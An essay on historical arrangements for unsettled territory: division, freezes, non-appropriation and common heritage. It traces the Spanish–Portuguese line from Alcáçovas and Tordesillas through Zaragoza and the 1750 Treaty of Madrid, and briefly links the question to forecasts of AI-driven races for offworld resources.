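# Historical precedents for freezing or dividing claims to unsettled territory

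## Claims to unsettled territory and the choice between dividing and deferring

States have several times wanted the same place before any of them could use it, such as an ocean that no ship had crossed, Antarctica, the Moon or the deep seabed. Each state could make a sovereignty claim, an assertion that a territory is legally its own, whether or not others accept it. Each also had reason to fear that a rival would arrive first and shut it out. Governments in this position have tried four kinds of agreement: dividing the place, freezing their claims to it, forbidding anyone to own it, and managing it together.

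Division allots shares now, often before anyone knows what they contain. Spain and Portugal did this in 1494, when they drew a line through an ocean that neither had mapped. Each side learns where it may go, and the dispute ends while little is at stake. But one share may turn out rich and the other barren, and by then the line may be very hard to move. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in.

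A freeze leaves existing claims as they stand and stops anyone from strengthening, adding or losing one while it lasts. Twelve states chose this for Antarctica in 1959. Such treaties usually rely on a without-prejudice clause, which means that nothing done under the treaty counts for or against any party's claim. A government can therefore sign without giving up its own claim or recognizing a rival's, but the freeze resolves little. Seven states still hold claims in Antarctica, and those of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. If the freeze ended, that dispute would resume, perhaps when the land was worth much more.

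Under a non-appropriation rule, no state may acquire the territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies this rule to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The rule removes the incentive to race for territory, since planting a flag gives a state no title to it. But a ban on ownership does not by itself settle how the territory may be used, including whether a mining company may keep the ore it digs up or which of two companies may dig at the better spot.

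Under the last option, the area becomes the common heritage of mankind. It belongs to no state, and an international body manages its resources and shares the benefits among all countries. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea applied this arrangement to the deep seabed. Countries without the technology to reach the seabed stand to receive a share of what others bring up. But the body has to license miners and distribute the money, and the states that could mine alone have the least reason to join.

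Division is the only one of the four that settles who gets what. A freeze, the plainest form of deferral, leaves ownership open until a date, an event or a later agreement. The other two settle that no state will be sovereign, but can still defer who may take what, and on which terms. Some treaties also contain a review clause, which lets the parties reopen the rules after a set time or event.

RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) makes the case for agreeing on rules early. The title refers to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know which position they will occupy under them. By this argument, if a country's miners had already found platinum on the Moon in 1966, its diplomats would have bargained over the Outer Space Treaty with that platinum in mind. The argument works best when the parties are about equally ignorant. A state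 that already has the ships or rockets has a fair idea of who will benefit, and it can hold out for rules that suit it. The same ignorance also has a drawback, because it keeps the parties from foreseeing the harm they may do.

### How a state acquires territory

Where no special agreement exists, ownership of territory depends on general international law, which recognises several ways of acquiring it. A state may occupy land that belongs to nobody, or receive land from another state by treaty (cession). It may gain a little land when a river or a volcano adds to its coast. Governing a place peacefully for a long time, without objection from others, can also give a state title to it. Conquest was once recognised too, but it lost that status during the twentieth century, and the United Nations Charter now prohibits force against a state's territory.

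Discovery is a weaker basis for a claim to territory than its fame suggests. The leading authority is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), which concerned an isolated island between Mindanao in the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. An American general, Leonard Wood, visited the island in January 1906 and found that the Dutch regarded it as theirs. The United States argued that Spain had discovered the island in the sixteenth century and had ceded it in 1898 along with the rest of the Philippines. The Netherlands replied that it had exercised authority there since 1677 or earlier, through agreements with native princes.

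Max Huber, the Swiss arbitrator, decided for the Netherlands. He was willing to assume that in the early 1500s sighting land had been enough to make Spain sovereign over it. But he held that although a right arises under the law of its day, to keep it, the holder must meet the law's requirements as they change. By the nineteenth century the law required effective occupation, meaning that the claimant had to actually govern the place. If discovery had instead given Spain only an "inchoate" title, that title would have lapsed unless effective occupation followed within a reasonable time. Spain's claim failed either way, because the reports of its voyages recorded only that someone had seen an island.

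The 1898 treaty did not help the United States, because Spain could not transfer more than it possessed, and Huber held that no treaty can dispose of the rights of independent third powers. This rule limits every agreement to divide territory. Huber accepted that neighbours may bind each other by drawing a line, even in the interior of scarcely explored continents, but the line does not bind a third state that later sends settlers and officials.

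Huber insisted on actual government because states have no authority above them. A national court can protect an owner who never visits his land, but between states, he thought, sovereignty without any visible exercise would be an empty right. He also thought that a sovereign must, in return for its rights, protect other states' rights and their nationals within its territory. He allowed that a state need do less in uninhabited regions than in inhabited ones.

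The rule makes sense for an island with villages on it but fits less well where nobody can live, since it is hard to say what governing an ice sheet would involve. It also rewards haste, because a state that waits out of caution may find that a bolder one has built a post and acquired the better title. Much of the appeal of a special agreement of any kind is that it can remove this incentive.

### Land open to the first taker and areas no one may own

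A state can acquire only certain kinds of territory by occupation, a rule that draws on Roman law. In Roman law, a wild animal was *res nullius*, nobody's thing, and belonged to whoever caught it. The air, running water and the sea were *res communis*, common to all, so anyone could use them but nobody could own them. Lawyers later extended both ideas to territory. *Terra nullius* is land that belongs to no one and is open to the first state that occupies it, while the high seas are the standard example of an area common to all.

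Huber's description of places that "cannot or do not yet form the territory of a State" covers both the high seas, which cannot become territory, and land without a master, which has not yet become territory. Any state may act in either without asking permission, but the long-term effect differs. On terra nullius, a flag, a garrison and a magistrate can eventually establish sovereignty, so waiting is dangerous. In a common area they earn no title, so a state can wait without weakening its legal position, although others may take the fish first.

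Whether a territory is terra nullius or a common area therefore matters a good deal, and lawyers have never agreed on the status of some places. Some regard Antarctica as terra nullius, wholly or in part, and others treat it as a common area. A freeze lets the parties carry on without settling the question. Non-appropriation settles it by agreement, giving the territory much the same legal status as the high seas. The common heritage principle also provides for a body to manage the territory.

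Claimants have often called land "unsettled" while ignoring the people who lived there. As early as 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that the peoples of the Americas owned and ruled their lands, and that discovery alone gave Spain no right to them. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, however, wrote in 1758 that peoples who hunted or herded over wide territories instead of farming them had no cause to complain if more industrious nations took a part. Australia's High Court did not reject the idea that the continent had been terra nullius until 1992.

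The modern rule comes from the International Court of Justice, in *Western Sahara (Advisory Opinion)* (1975). The United Nations General Assembly had asked whether the territory was terra nullius, or land belonging to no one, when Spain began to colonise it in 1884, and the Court answered that it was not. The inhabitants were nomads, but they lived in organised tribes under chiefs who could represent them. The Court found that states in that period did not treat the land of such peoples as terra nullius, and that a colonising power normally acquired it through agreements with local rulers. Spain had done so, and its royal order of December 1884 cited documents that the coastal tribes had signed.

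This is better evidence of what governments professed in the 1880s than of how fairly they acted. The judges heard conflicting views on the legal value of agreements with chiefs but did not rule on them, because the question before them did not require it. Such agreements can also benefit the colonist more than the people who sign them. In the Palmas dispute, the Dutch based their case on agreements with native princes, but the two governments had already agreed that the island could belong only to one of them, so its inhabitants could not argue a claim of their own.

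Antarctica, the Moon and the deep seabed have no native peoples, but agreements about them still affect third parties, meaning states, peoples or other interests that did not make the agreement. Examples include a colony that became independent a few years after the signing and people not yet born.

### Why the question has returned

Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect it to bring far larger territories within reach. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, foresees a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and technology and wealth grow far faster than before. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the problems this would bring. The Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*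 (2025) warns that a country or company able to seize such resources could make a brief technical lead permanent. Almost all the other resources that anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system. These concerns depend on a forecast, and the same essay concedes that the people who would have to negotiate the rules do not take the prospect seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is vanishingly unlikely within ten to thirty years.

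The possible claimants in this debate include states and companies, but also value systems: moral or political outlooks, such as a religion, an ethical theory or an ideology, that would each use resources in their own way. The choice between dividing and deferring then takes a new form. Should rival value systems fix their shares before advanced AI arrives, or only after much more reflection? Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes delay as the widely held view, and defends some early deals as exceptions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

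Value systems also raise the problem of moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral principles are correct rather than about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates factual doubt with a physician who cannot tell which of two drugs will cure her patient and which will kill him. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a donor torn between a moral theory on which she should pay for deworming pills for distant children and one on which she should support local soup kitchens.

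Their donor could split her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, much as a treaty divides territory between states. Kaczmarek and his co-authors find this attractive but show where it fails. If she gave half to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the gifts would cancel out, and both theories would have preferred her to buy mosquito nets. Division among value systems carries the same risk wherever one share can undo the work of another. Deferral offers more here than it does to states, because a person who waits may learn what is worth doing with a territory as well as what it contains.

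### Five tests of an arrangement

An agreement about unsettled territory can succeed in one respect and fail badly in another, so five separate tests are more informative than a single verdict of success or failure.

1. The parties complied: the states that made the agreement kept to it in practice.
2. Outsiders respected it: states that had not signed went along with it, or at least did not defy it.
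3. It prevented fighting over the territory.
4. It survived the discovery of value, when someone found riches in the territory or invented a way to reach them.
5. It treated absent parties acceptably, including any inhabitants, states that did not yet exist and later generations.

A government gives up nothing by staying out of a territory it cannot reach, so decades of compliance may show only that nobody had the ships or drills to break the agreement. The most demanding test of the parties' commitment therefore comes when someone discovers something valuable there. Until that happens, the agreement's record is incomplete, however long it has lasted.

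It is hard to tell whether an agreement kept the peace, because two states may also leave a place alone when it is remote and they are busy elsewhere. The strongest evidence comes from a moment when one of them had both the means and a motive to fight but bargained under the agreement instead. The agreement's effect on outsiders needs a separate test because, as Huber explained, a line can hold perfectly between the two powers that drew it and have no effect on a third.

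How an agreement should treat absent parties is a moral question, and moral standards change. A reasonable minimum is that the agreement should leave them no worse off than they would have been without it, and give them some way to object or to join later. Using Huber's distinction between creating a right and keeping it, one can judge the making of an agreement by the standards of its own day and its continuation by later standards. This test is less lenient towards the older treaties than it sounds, since Vitoria raised his objection only forty-five years after Spain and Portugal drew their line.

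## Spain and Portugal divide an unknown ocean, 1479 to 1529

Before they drew the line of 1494, Spain and Portugal had already divided part of the Atlantic in a settlement that ended a war. In 1475 Afonso V of Portugal invaded Castile in support of a rival to Queen Isabella. While the armies fought on land, Castilian ships broke into the trade of Guinea, the West African coast that the Portuguese had been exploring for decades. Portugal based its monopoly there on a papal bull of 1455 (a formal letter from the pope), but Castile had never accepted it.

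In the Treaty of Alcáçovas, signed in September 1479, each side kept roughly what it could hold. Isabella and her husband, Ferdinand of Aragon, promised to leave Portugal undisturbed in Guinea, the Azores, Madeira and the Cape Verde Islands, and in any other islands from the Canaries towards Guinea. Portugal gave up the Canaries. *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States* (Davenport, 1917) also reports that in April 1480 King Afonso of Portugal enforced the treaty by ordering his captains to capture any foreign ship they met inside the limits and throw its crew into the sea.

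Pope Sixtus IV confirmed this part of the treaty in June 1481, in the bull *Aeterni regis*, which put the Church's authority behind a private bargain between two crowns. The bull also repeated an older grant giving the Order of Christ, a Portuguese military order, spiritual authority over lands "as far as the Indians". The historian Henry Harrisse argues in *The Diplomatic History of America* (1897) that Portuguese chroniclers confused this grant with the treaty and so credited their king with a treaty right to everything between Africa and the Indies. The treaty covered only the African side of the Atlantic, but its negotiators had specified a direction, "towards Guinea", and no western limit, because nobody expected to find anything to the west.

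Columbus exposed the gap in March 1493, when bad weather drove him into the Tagus on his way home. On 9 March he told John II, Afonso's son and successor, what he had found. The king replied that under the treaty the new lands belonged to Portugal. Columbus said that he had never seen the treaty and knew only that his sovereigns had ordered him to keep away from Guinea and from the Portuguese gold-trading post known as the Mine. Harrisse thinks John was wrong about what the treaty said, but the king's alarm is easy to understand. Portugal had spent years looking for a way around Africa to the Indies, a word that then covered almost everything from East Africa to Japan, and Columbus believed he had reached them.

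### The pope's line of 1493

Ferdinand and Isabella sent the news to Rome without waiting for Columbus to reach their court. Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard, answered with three bulls, dated 3 and 4 May 1493. In the first two he granted Spain the lands that Columbus had found and any that its ships might find in the west, unless a Christian prince already held them. In the third he limited the grant to lands beyond a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues (roughly 600 km) west and south of any of the Azores or Cape Verde Islands.

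This made little geographic sense, because the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands lie at different longitudes and no single meridian can run 100 leagues west of both. With the league that Spanish experts used in the 1520s, a line measured from the Cape Verde Islands falls near 31° west of Greenwich, in open sea, and leaves Spain all of Brazil, which was unknown in Rome when the line was drawn. Measured from the westernmost of the Azores, the line falls near 39° W and cuts off Brazil's eastern bulge.

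Harrisse searched the Roman archives and found no trace of a protest, though many accounts treat the line as a concession that Portugal extracted from the pope. He doubted that anyone could have lodged a protest and won it in the single day between the bulls. He guessed that Alexander's scientific advisers picked 100 leagues as a safe distance from islands that Portugal already owned.

The fourth bull, *Dudum siquidem*, of late September, was worse for Portugal. Alexander now extended Spain's grant to any lands its ships reached by sailing west or south, including lands belonging to India, even if earlier popes had granted them to others. Bartolomeu Dias had rounded the southern tip of Africa for Portugal only a few years before. Portugal kept that route to India, but under the bull Spain could claim lands there if its ships reached them first by sailing west.

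### What each crown wanted and what it knew

In the spring of 1493 John also openly fitted out a fleet under Francisco de Almeida to take possession of the new lands. Ferdinand and Isabella asked the Duke of Medina-Sidonia to hold his ships ready, and sent an envoy to Lisbon to propose talks. John agreed to keep the fleet in port while his ambassadors travelled. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy. Both sides had the means and a motive to fight in 1493, so their decision to bargain is evidence that they preferred a settlement.

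The talks took almost a year. The first round, at Barcelona in August, failed because, as the Spanish sovereigns complained to Columbus, the Portuguese envoys did not know what belonged to Spain. A Spanish embassy to Portugal that winter also failed. The Spanish chronicler Zurita, writing some eighty years later, says that John had first proposed an east–west line through the Canaries, with Portugal taking everything to the south. That would have given John all of Columbus's islands, but Harrisse could find no document to support the story. In March 1494 John sent new envoys with power to divide the sea, and they negotiated with Ferdinand and Isabella in person, without involving the pope.

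Portugal complained that a boundary only 100 leagues out left too little room for its ships, which sailed constantly to the Cape Verde Islands and Guinea. Edward Gaylord Bourne, in his introduction to Blair and Robertson's document collection *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, considers this complaint reasonable but John's wider claim under the 1479 treaty hardly valid. The Portuguese asked for a meridian about halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries. Columbus had put his islands more than 900 leagues from the Canaries, so as far as Ferdinand and Isabella knew, agreeing meant giving up only open ocean.

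Historians have long disagreed about whether John also knew of land in that water. Davenport reports that he wanted the larger zone because he was certain that it contained "famous lands and things". In September 1493 Ferdinand and Isabella wrote to Columbus that, since their meetings with the Portuguese, some people believed there were islands and mainlands between the pope's line and the African route, perhaps richer than all the others. They asked him whether they should have the bull amended. Historians who think Portugal already knew of Brazil also point out that Pedro Álvares Cabral, who landed there in April 1500 on his way to India, came ashore about twelve degrees south of the cape where a ship blown off course would most likely have met the coast.

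Cabral's landfall in 1500, though, is weak evidence of what the Portuguese knew in 1494, because their ships had sailed to India and back since the treaty and could have found signs of land on the way. Harrisse holds that nobody in 1494 suspected a continent so far to the east, and he once suggested that the Portuguese were interested in imaginary islands that mapmakers drew in the north-west Atlantic. The lack of archival evidence proves little either way, because a king who knew of a coast on Spain's side of the papal line had good reason to keep it secret until he had moved the line. John probably had a strong hunch that land was there, but the need for sea room would explain his demand even if he did not.

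Neither Spain nor Portugal knew what lay in the ocean they were dividing, but each expected to come out ahead. Spain believed it already held the edge of Asia, and Portugal believed its half contained something Spain had overlooked. They could agree partly because of these expectations, which matters for the argument that parties bargain more fairly when they cannot see what they are dividing.

### The terms of the treaty

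The envoys signed the *Treaty of Tordesillas* on 7 June 1494, in a small town near Valladolid. They did not mention the bulls or any earlier line in the text. They set a straight boundary from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. All lands that the Portuguese had found or would find east of it belonged to Portugal forever, and all those that the Spanish had found or would find west of it belonged to Spain.

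Neither crown was to send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a ship found land on the wrong side anyway, its sovereign had to surrender the land to the other crown immediately. This removed the usual reward for haste, so each crown could explore its own half without racing the other.

Spanish ships had to cross Portugal's half of the ocean to reach Spain's, so Portugal made one exception and granted them free passage at all times. The ships had to sail directly to their destination, could leave their course only in bad weather, and could not claim anything on the way.

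Columbus presented a harder problem, because he was in the Caribbean on his second voyage and might already have found land in the stretch of ocean that Spain was about to concede. The envoys at Tordesillas chose a cut-off date of 20 June, thirteen days ahead, and divided the stretch in two. Portugal would get any land that Spanish ships had found by then in the first 250 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and Spain would keep any they had found in the remaining 120 leagues. Anything found later in either part would go to Portugal. Since news from the Caribbean took weeks to arrive, neither side could know which of them would benefit from the clause.

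The two crowns agreed to locate the line by a joint voyage. Within ten months, each would send one or two caravels (small ships) to meet at Grand Canary. The ships would carry equal numbers of pilots, astronomers and sailors from each side, and some of each crown's men would travel in the other's ships so that neither could falsify the measurements. The ships would sail due west from the Cape Verde Islands for the full distance. The experts would then sign a document recording the spot, which neither crown could ever dispute. If the line crossed land, they would build a tower where it met the coast and a row of markers inland. The line was meant to be permanent, but the two crowns replaced it in 1750.

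The envoys swore on the Gospels to keep these terms. They also swore not to ask the pope to release them from the oath, and not to use a release if he offered one. In the next clause they asked him to confirm the treaty and to punish anyone who broke it. The oath kept a future pope, perhaps another Spaniard, from freeing one party. Harrisse suggests that the confirmation was chiefly a defence against other Christian princes, who had promised nothing and who later ignored the line. Julius II confirmed the treaty in 1506.

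The treaty had no review clause, no arbitrator, and no provision for what would happen if the caravels did not sail. It did not mention the people already living on either side of the line. It also affected Columbus, who was not a party to it. His contract with the crown gave him a share of the profits from Spain's ocean, and moving the boundary west reduced the area that share covered. He never accepted the change. In the will he confirmed the day before he died in 1506, he still described the line as lying 100 leagues out.

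### Measuring 370 leagues

The caravels never sailed. In August 1494 Ferdinand and Isabella asked Columbus to come home and take part, or to send his brother, because fixing the line seemed to them "a very difficult thing, requiring much science and confidence". In the spring of 1495 the two crowns postponed the voyage. Experts would first meet on the frontier that July to agree on a method, and the ships would leave within ten months after either side gave notice. The experts did not meet, and Harrisse found no further record of the matter for at least the next ten years. Neither crown had much reason to pursue it, since neither had settlers near the line.

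The voyage might not have helped much. Pilots of the time could find their latitude from the sun or the Pole Star, but they had no reliable way to find their longitude. Half a century later Sebastian Cabot, the chief pilot of Spain, was still recommending a method that by Harrisse's estimate could be off by sixty degrees, a sixth of the way round the world. The caravels could have estimated each day's run and agreed on a spot, but the next ship could not have found it again.

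The line was no easier to place on paper, because the envoys did not name the island from which to measure. The Cape Verde group stretches across 2°40′ of longitude, so the choice of island could move the line by almost 300 km. The envoys also did not define the league or say how many leagues made a degree, which depended on how large one thought the Earth was.

The second omission was more serious. Jaume Ferrer, the Catalan expert whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted in 1495, put the Earth's circumference at 7,875 leagues. By that figure, 370 leagues at the equator is 370 × 360 ÷ 7,875, or about 17 degrees. In 1524 Fernando Columbus, Christopher's son, argued for a circumference of 5,100 leagues, which makes the same distance about 26 degrees. Both results are a little higher at the latitude of the Cape Verde Islands, where degrees of longitude are shorter. Two mathematicians working in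 good faith could therefore read the treaty the same way and still place the line nine degrees apart.

Harrisse worked out where five of the main estimates would fall on a modern map. He converted an expert's leagues into real distances if the expert had left figures, and compared the map's coastline with the real one if only a map survived.

| Estimate | Basis | Line on the real globe |
|---|---|---|
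| Cantino map, Portuguese, 1502 | Where the line meets the drawn coast | 42°30′ W |
| Ferrer, Spanish, 1495 | Earth of 7,875 leagues, counted from the middle of the islands | 45°37′ W |
| Enciso, Spanish, 1518 | Earth of 6,000 leagues, counted from Fogo | 45°38′ W |
| Spanish experts at Badajoz, 1524 | Earth of 6,300 leagues, counted from Santo Antão | 46°36′ W |
| Ribeiro map, Spanish, 1529 | Where the line meets the drawn coast | 49°45′ W |

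The estimates span 7°15′ of longitude, or roughly 800 km at the equator, where a degree is about 111.3 km. The Cantino line puts the site of Rio de Janeiro on Spain's side. Ferrer's line puts it on Portugal's side, and Ribeiro's also puts the site of São Paulo there.

The minutes of arc in the table are more precise than the evidence supports. Ferrer calculated that the line lay 18 degrees west of his starting island, which is 42°25′ W if one counts degrees. The higher figure in the table comes from measuring his leagues on the real Earth, which is smaller than he thought. The treaty allowed either procedure. For the Ribeiro map, Harrisse admits he had to guess. Ferrer and Enciso agree to within a minute only because Harrisse gives their leagues the same length and starts both measurements from the same island. Davenport, counting from the westernmost island, puts the line at about 46° W,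 a sensible middle figure.

The Portuguese map gives Portugal the least of Brazil, and the map by Diogo Ribeiro, who worked for the Spanish crown, gives it the most. Harrisse does not accuse Ribeiro of bias, but by 1529 Spain had a good reason to give Portugal more of Brazil. Moving the dividing line west there also moved it west on the other side of the world, which strengthened Spain's claim to the Moluccas.

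### The far side of the globe

The envoys at Tordesillas divided an ocean, and nothing in their text suggests that they also divided the globe. Bourne, in the introduction to Blair and Robertson, reads the bulls and the treaty as leaving Portugal free to explore and claim land to the east and Spain to the west. On his reading, if their explorers met on the far side of the globe, whichever country found a place first would own it. Ferrer understood the treaty in much the same way in 1495, advising that Spain's share ran westward round to the Arabian Gulf, provided that its ships got there first.

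The treaty ended the competition in the Atlantic but not in Asia, where Portugal took an early lead. Its ships reached India in 1498, captured Malacca, the great market of the spice trade, in 1511, and arrived the next year at the Moluccas, small islands in what is now Indonesia that were the only source of cloves. In 1514 Pope Leo X granted Portugal everything it discovered by sailing east, even places more than halfway around the Earth.

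The idea of a line around the whole world came from the Spanish side, which was losing to Portugal. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese navigator, had a friend named Francisco Serrão who lived in the Moluccas. Serrão wrote to him about the islands and seems to have exaggerated how far east of Malacca they lay. Magellan concluded that they might be nearer to Spain's side, and he took the idea to the young Spanish king, who soon became the Emperor Charles V. If the Atlantic line continued over the poles and down the other side of the Earth, it would divide the world in half, and the Moluccas might fall in Spain's half. Magellan died in the Philippines, but his ships reached the Moluccas in November 1521.

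Both governments then argued as if the treaty had always meant this. Portugal could have kept to the older reading and based its claim on its ships having arrived first. Davenport's documents show that it instead negotiated over where the line ran, and so accepted the only reading under which it could lose.

Extending the line around the globe also meant that each crown could gain territory on one side only by losing it on the other. If Portugal pushed the Atlantic line west to gain land in Brazil, the line in Asia moved west by the same number of degrees, bringing Spain's half closer to Malacca. Spain faced the same trade-off in reverse. A Spanish official, Alonso de Zuazo, missed this in 1518 when he assured his king that Portugal was occupying far too much of Brazil and that Malacca also belonged to Spain, since no single line could have made both claims true.

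A Spanish map of 1522 made the largest claim, placing the Asian end of the line through Sumatra, at about 98° E. On the real globe, the other end of that circle lies at 82° W, west of the entire South American mainland. That line would have given Spain Malacca but left Peru, which Spain had not yet conquered, to Portugal.

### Badajoz and Zaragoza

In the spring of 1524 the two crowns held the meeting of experts that they had planned for 1495. Astronomers, mapmakers and pilots from both sides met on the frontier near Badajoz. The Spanish party put the Atlantic line a little over 22 degrees west of Santo Antão, the westernmost of the Cape Verde Islands, and the Portuguese produced a globe with the line 21°30′ west of the same island. Thirty years after the treaty, the two positions differed by about 70 km. Davenport notes that Portugal changed its starting island over the years, claiming "now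 one and now another" of the group as its interests changed.

The experts could not settle how far the Moluccas lay from the line. Nobody had a way to measure the distance, and each side brought maps that placed the islands in its own half. The meeting ended after about a month with nothing decided. In the islands, the Portuguese had built a fort on Ternate, a Spanish expedition soon built another on neighbouring Tidore, and the two garrisons fought intermittently for years.

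After measurement failed to settle the dispute over the Moluccas, Charles sold his claim to Portugal. He was at war with France and short of funds, and he could not easily have brought the cloves home because Spanish captains had not found a way to sail back across the Pacific. In the Treaty of Zaragoza of 22 April 1529, he gave up all his rights in the islands for 350,000 ducats, against the wishes of the Castilian parliament. The parties drew a new boundary in the Pacific, 297½ leagues east of the islands. This time they also gave the distance in degrees, as 17, so one degree equalled 17½ leagues.

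Charles had only pawned the islands. He could cancel the agreement at any time by repaying the money, and both crowns would then have the same rights as before, but he never repaid it. The treaty thus divided the use of the territory and deferred the question of who owned it.

The experts at Badajoz could not determine whose half the Moluccas lay in, but it can be calculated from modern longitudes. Portugal's half ran east from the Atlantic line to the opposite meridian, whose east longitude is 180° minus the west longitude of the Atlantic line. That meridian is 137°30′ E for the Cantino line, 134°23′ E for Ferrer's, 134°22′ E for Enciso's, 133°24′ E for the Spanish line at Badajoz, and 130°15′ E for Ribeiro's. Ternate, the chief island of the Moluccas, lies at 127°20′ E, so it falls on Portugal's side on all five estimates, by about 320 km for Ribeiro's line and 1,130 km for Cantino's.

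The islands would have been Spanish only if the Atlantic line lay west of 52°40′ W. One of Harrisse's calculations, using other measurements from Ribeiro's map, put the line at 52°47′ W, which would place Ternate about 13 km inside Spain's half. He took the mismatch with his other results as a sign that maps of the period were scientifically unreliable, and he did not adopt the figure. No reading based on the experts' own leagues comes close to that figure.

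Portugal paid 350,000 ducats for islands that an equal division of the globe would have given it anyway. King John III still had good reason to pay, because he could not have proved his claim and he was buying an end to a war on the other side of the world. The new boundary also gave Portugal more than half the globe. It stood at about 144° E, while an equal division based on an Atlantic line at 46° W would have put it at 134° E.

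If the two crowns had treated the Zaragoza line as one side of an equal division of the globe, the other side would have run through the Atlantic near 36° W and left Portugal only a sliver of Brazil. They did not try to do this, and the treaty of 1529 contained nothing about the line in America. Harrisse points out that the parties' position there was exactly what it had been on the day they signed at Tordesillas.

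## What became of the Spanish–Portuguese line after 1529

Spain and Portugal never marked the line of 1494 on the ground, and they did not renounce it until 1750. Until then, each crown kept to the division except where it had something to gain by crossing it.

The division held best in West Africa. Spain had agreed to stay out of Guinea in 1479, and for almost three hundred years it acquired no post on that coast. Staying out was a sacrifice, because Spain's American colonists wanted slaves. Spain instead bought captives from foreign contractors, at first mostly Portuguese, under a licence called the *asiento*.

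Spain broke the 1529 treaty in Asia by settling the Philippines. The treaty required Spain to stay east of a boundary near 144° E, and the islands lay some 20 degrees inside Portugal's zone. Even an equal division of the globe would have left them on Portugal's side. In 1564 an expedition under Miguel López de Legazpi left Mexico to settle them. Its navigator, the friar Andrés de Urdaneta, had warned King Philip II that the islands lay within the area Spain had pledged to Portugal. Officials in Mexico sealed the final orders, and Legazpi opened them only at sea. He settled on Cebu in 1565. A Portuguese fleet blockaded him there in 1568 and demanded that he leave, but he held out, and in 1571 he founded Manila.

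Portugal crossed the line in Brazil. Philip II of Spain inherited the Portuguese throne in 1580, and the two countries shared a king until 1640. They kept separate laws and colonies, so the line was still a legal boundary, but the king had little reason to police it against his own subjects. Raiders from São Paulo, the *bandeirantes*, marched inland to capture people to sell as slaves, and from the late 1620s they attacked Spanish missions. Between 1637 and 1639 Pedro Teixeira led an expedition up the Amazon to Quito and claimed land deep in Spain's half for Portugal. When Portugal broke away in 1640, its settlers stayed where they were. In about 1719 Portuguese settlers found gold near Cuiabá, more than 1,000 km west of a line at 46° W, and after that Portugal was unlikely to withdraw.

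### The fight over Colonia do Sacramento

In January 1680 the governor of Rio de Janeiro, Manuel Lobo, landed on the north bank of the Río de la Plata, across the water from Buenos Aires, and built a fort called Colonia do Sacramento. It lies near 57°50′ W, about eight degrees west of the westernmost of the five main estimates of the line. If the line had run far enough west to include Colonia in Portugal's half, its continuation on the other side of the globe would have put the Moluccas in Spain's.

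The governor of Buenos Aires stormed the fort that August. *El tratado de Tordesillas* (Romero García-Aranda, 2025) traces the century of treaties that followed. In 1681 Spain, too weak to risk a war, agreed to return Colonia provisionally. The agreement was an early freeze, under which Portugal could not add settlers and both crowns would share the surrounding country. A without-prejudice clause preserved each side's rights of possession and ownership "in their entire and legitimate value". Commissioners would meet within two months of ratification to decide who owned the place, and if they failed, the pope would rule.

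The commissioners met several times and consulted geographers but could not agree where the 370 leagues ended. Portugal then failed to appear before the pope, and it had never observed the limit on settlers. The freeze had a deadline and, unlike the treaty of 1494, an arbitrator, but it left Portugal in possession. Portugal's colony grew every year, and Portugal lost nothing when the talks collapsed.

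Spain ceded Colonia outright in 1701 to win Portugal's support in the coming war over the Spanish succession. Portugal changed sides, and Spain took the fort in 1705. Spain returned it under the Utrecht settlement of 1715, but the two crowns disagreed over how much land went with it. They fought again until France, Britain and the Netherlands mediated an armistice in 1737. Spain captured Colonia four times between 1680 and 1777 and returned it three times.

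### Madrid, El Pardo and San Ildefonso

By the late 1740s both governments wanted to settle the whole frontier. Spain still based its claims on the line of 1494, while Alexandre de Gusmão, the Brazilian-born secretary of King John V of Portugal, argued from possession. In the preamble to the Treaty of Madrid, signed on 13 January 1750, Spain objected to the Portuguese advance in South America. Portugal replied that Spain had exceeded its share by even more in Asia by occupying the Philippines, so neither crown could insist on the line without putting itself in the wrong.

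Spain and Portugal abolished the line in the 1750 Treaty of Madrid and adopted uti possidetis, the principle that each side keeps the land it already holds. Portugal kept most of the Amazon basin and the western goldfields, and Spain kept the Philippines. The new frontier followed rivers and mountains, which surveyors could find without knowing their longitude. The treaty also bound the colonists in South America to stay at peace even if Spain and Portugal fought in Europe. The Instituto Geográfico Militar, a military mapping institute, credits the English historian Robert Southey with first noticing how far ahead of its time this clause was.

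In 1946 the critic Virgilio Sampognaro, quoted by Romero García-Aranda, said Spain had thrown away more than six million square kilometres to which it had a clear right. But Spain had never governed most of that land and would have had to drive out the Portuguese to enforce its right.

In one important exception to uti possidetis, Portugal agreed to give Colonia to Spain in exchange for seven Jesuit missions east of the Uruguay River. The roughly 30,000 Guaraní who lived there were supposed to leave their towns and fields and move across the river, but they refused. Spain and Portugal, which had fought over this frontier for seventy years, sent a joint army against them and killed about 1,500 in a battle at Caiboaté in February 1756.

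The treaty also had powerful enemies in Europe. The encyclopedia article *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)* names the Portuguese minister Pombal and the future Charles III of Spain among them, and says the Portuguese did the most to subvert it. The two crowns annulled it at El Pardo on 12 February 1761. The Jesuits returned to their missions, and the annulment legally restored the pre-1750 frontier, although the settlers stayed where they were. Spain captured Colonia again in 1762 and gave it back in 1763.

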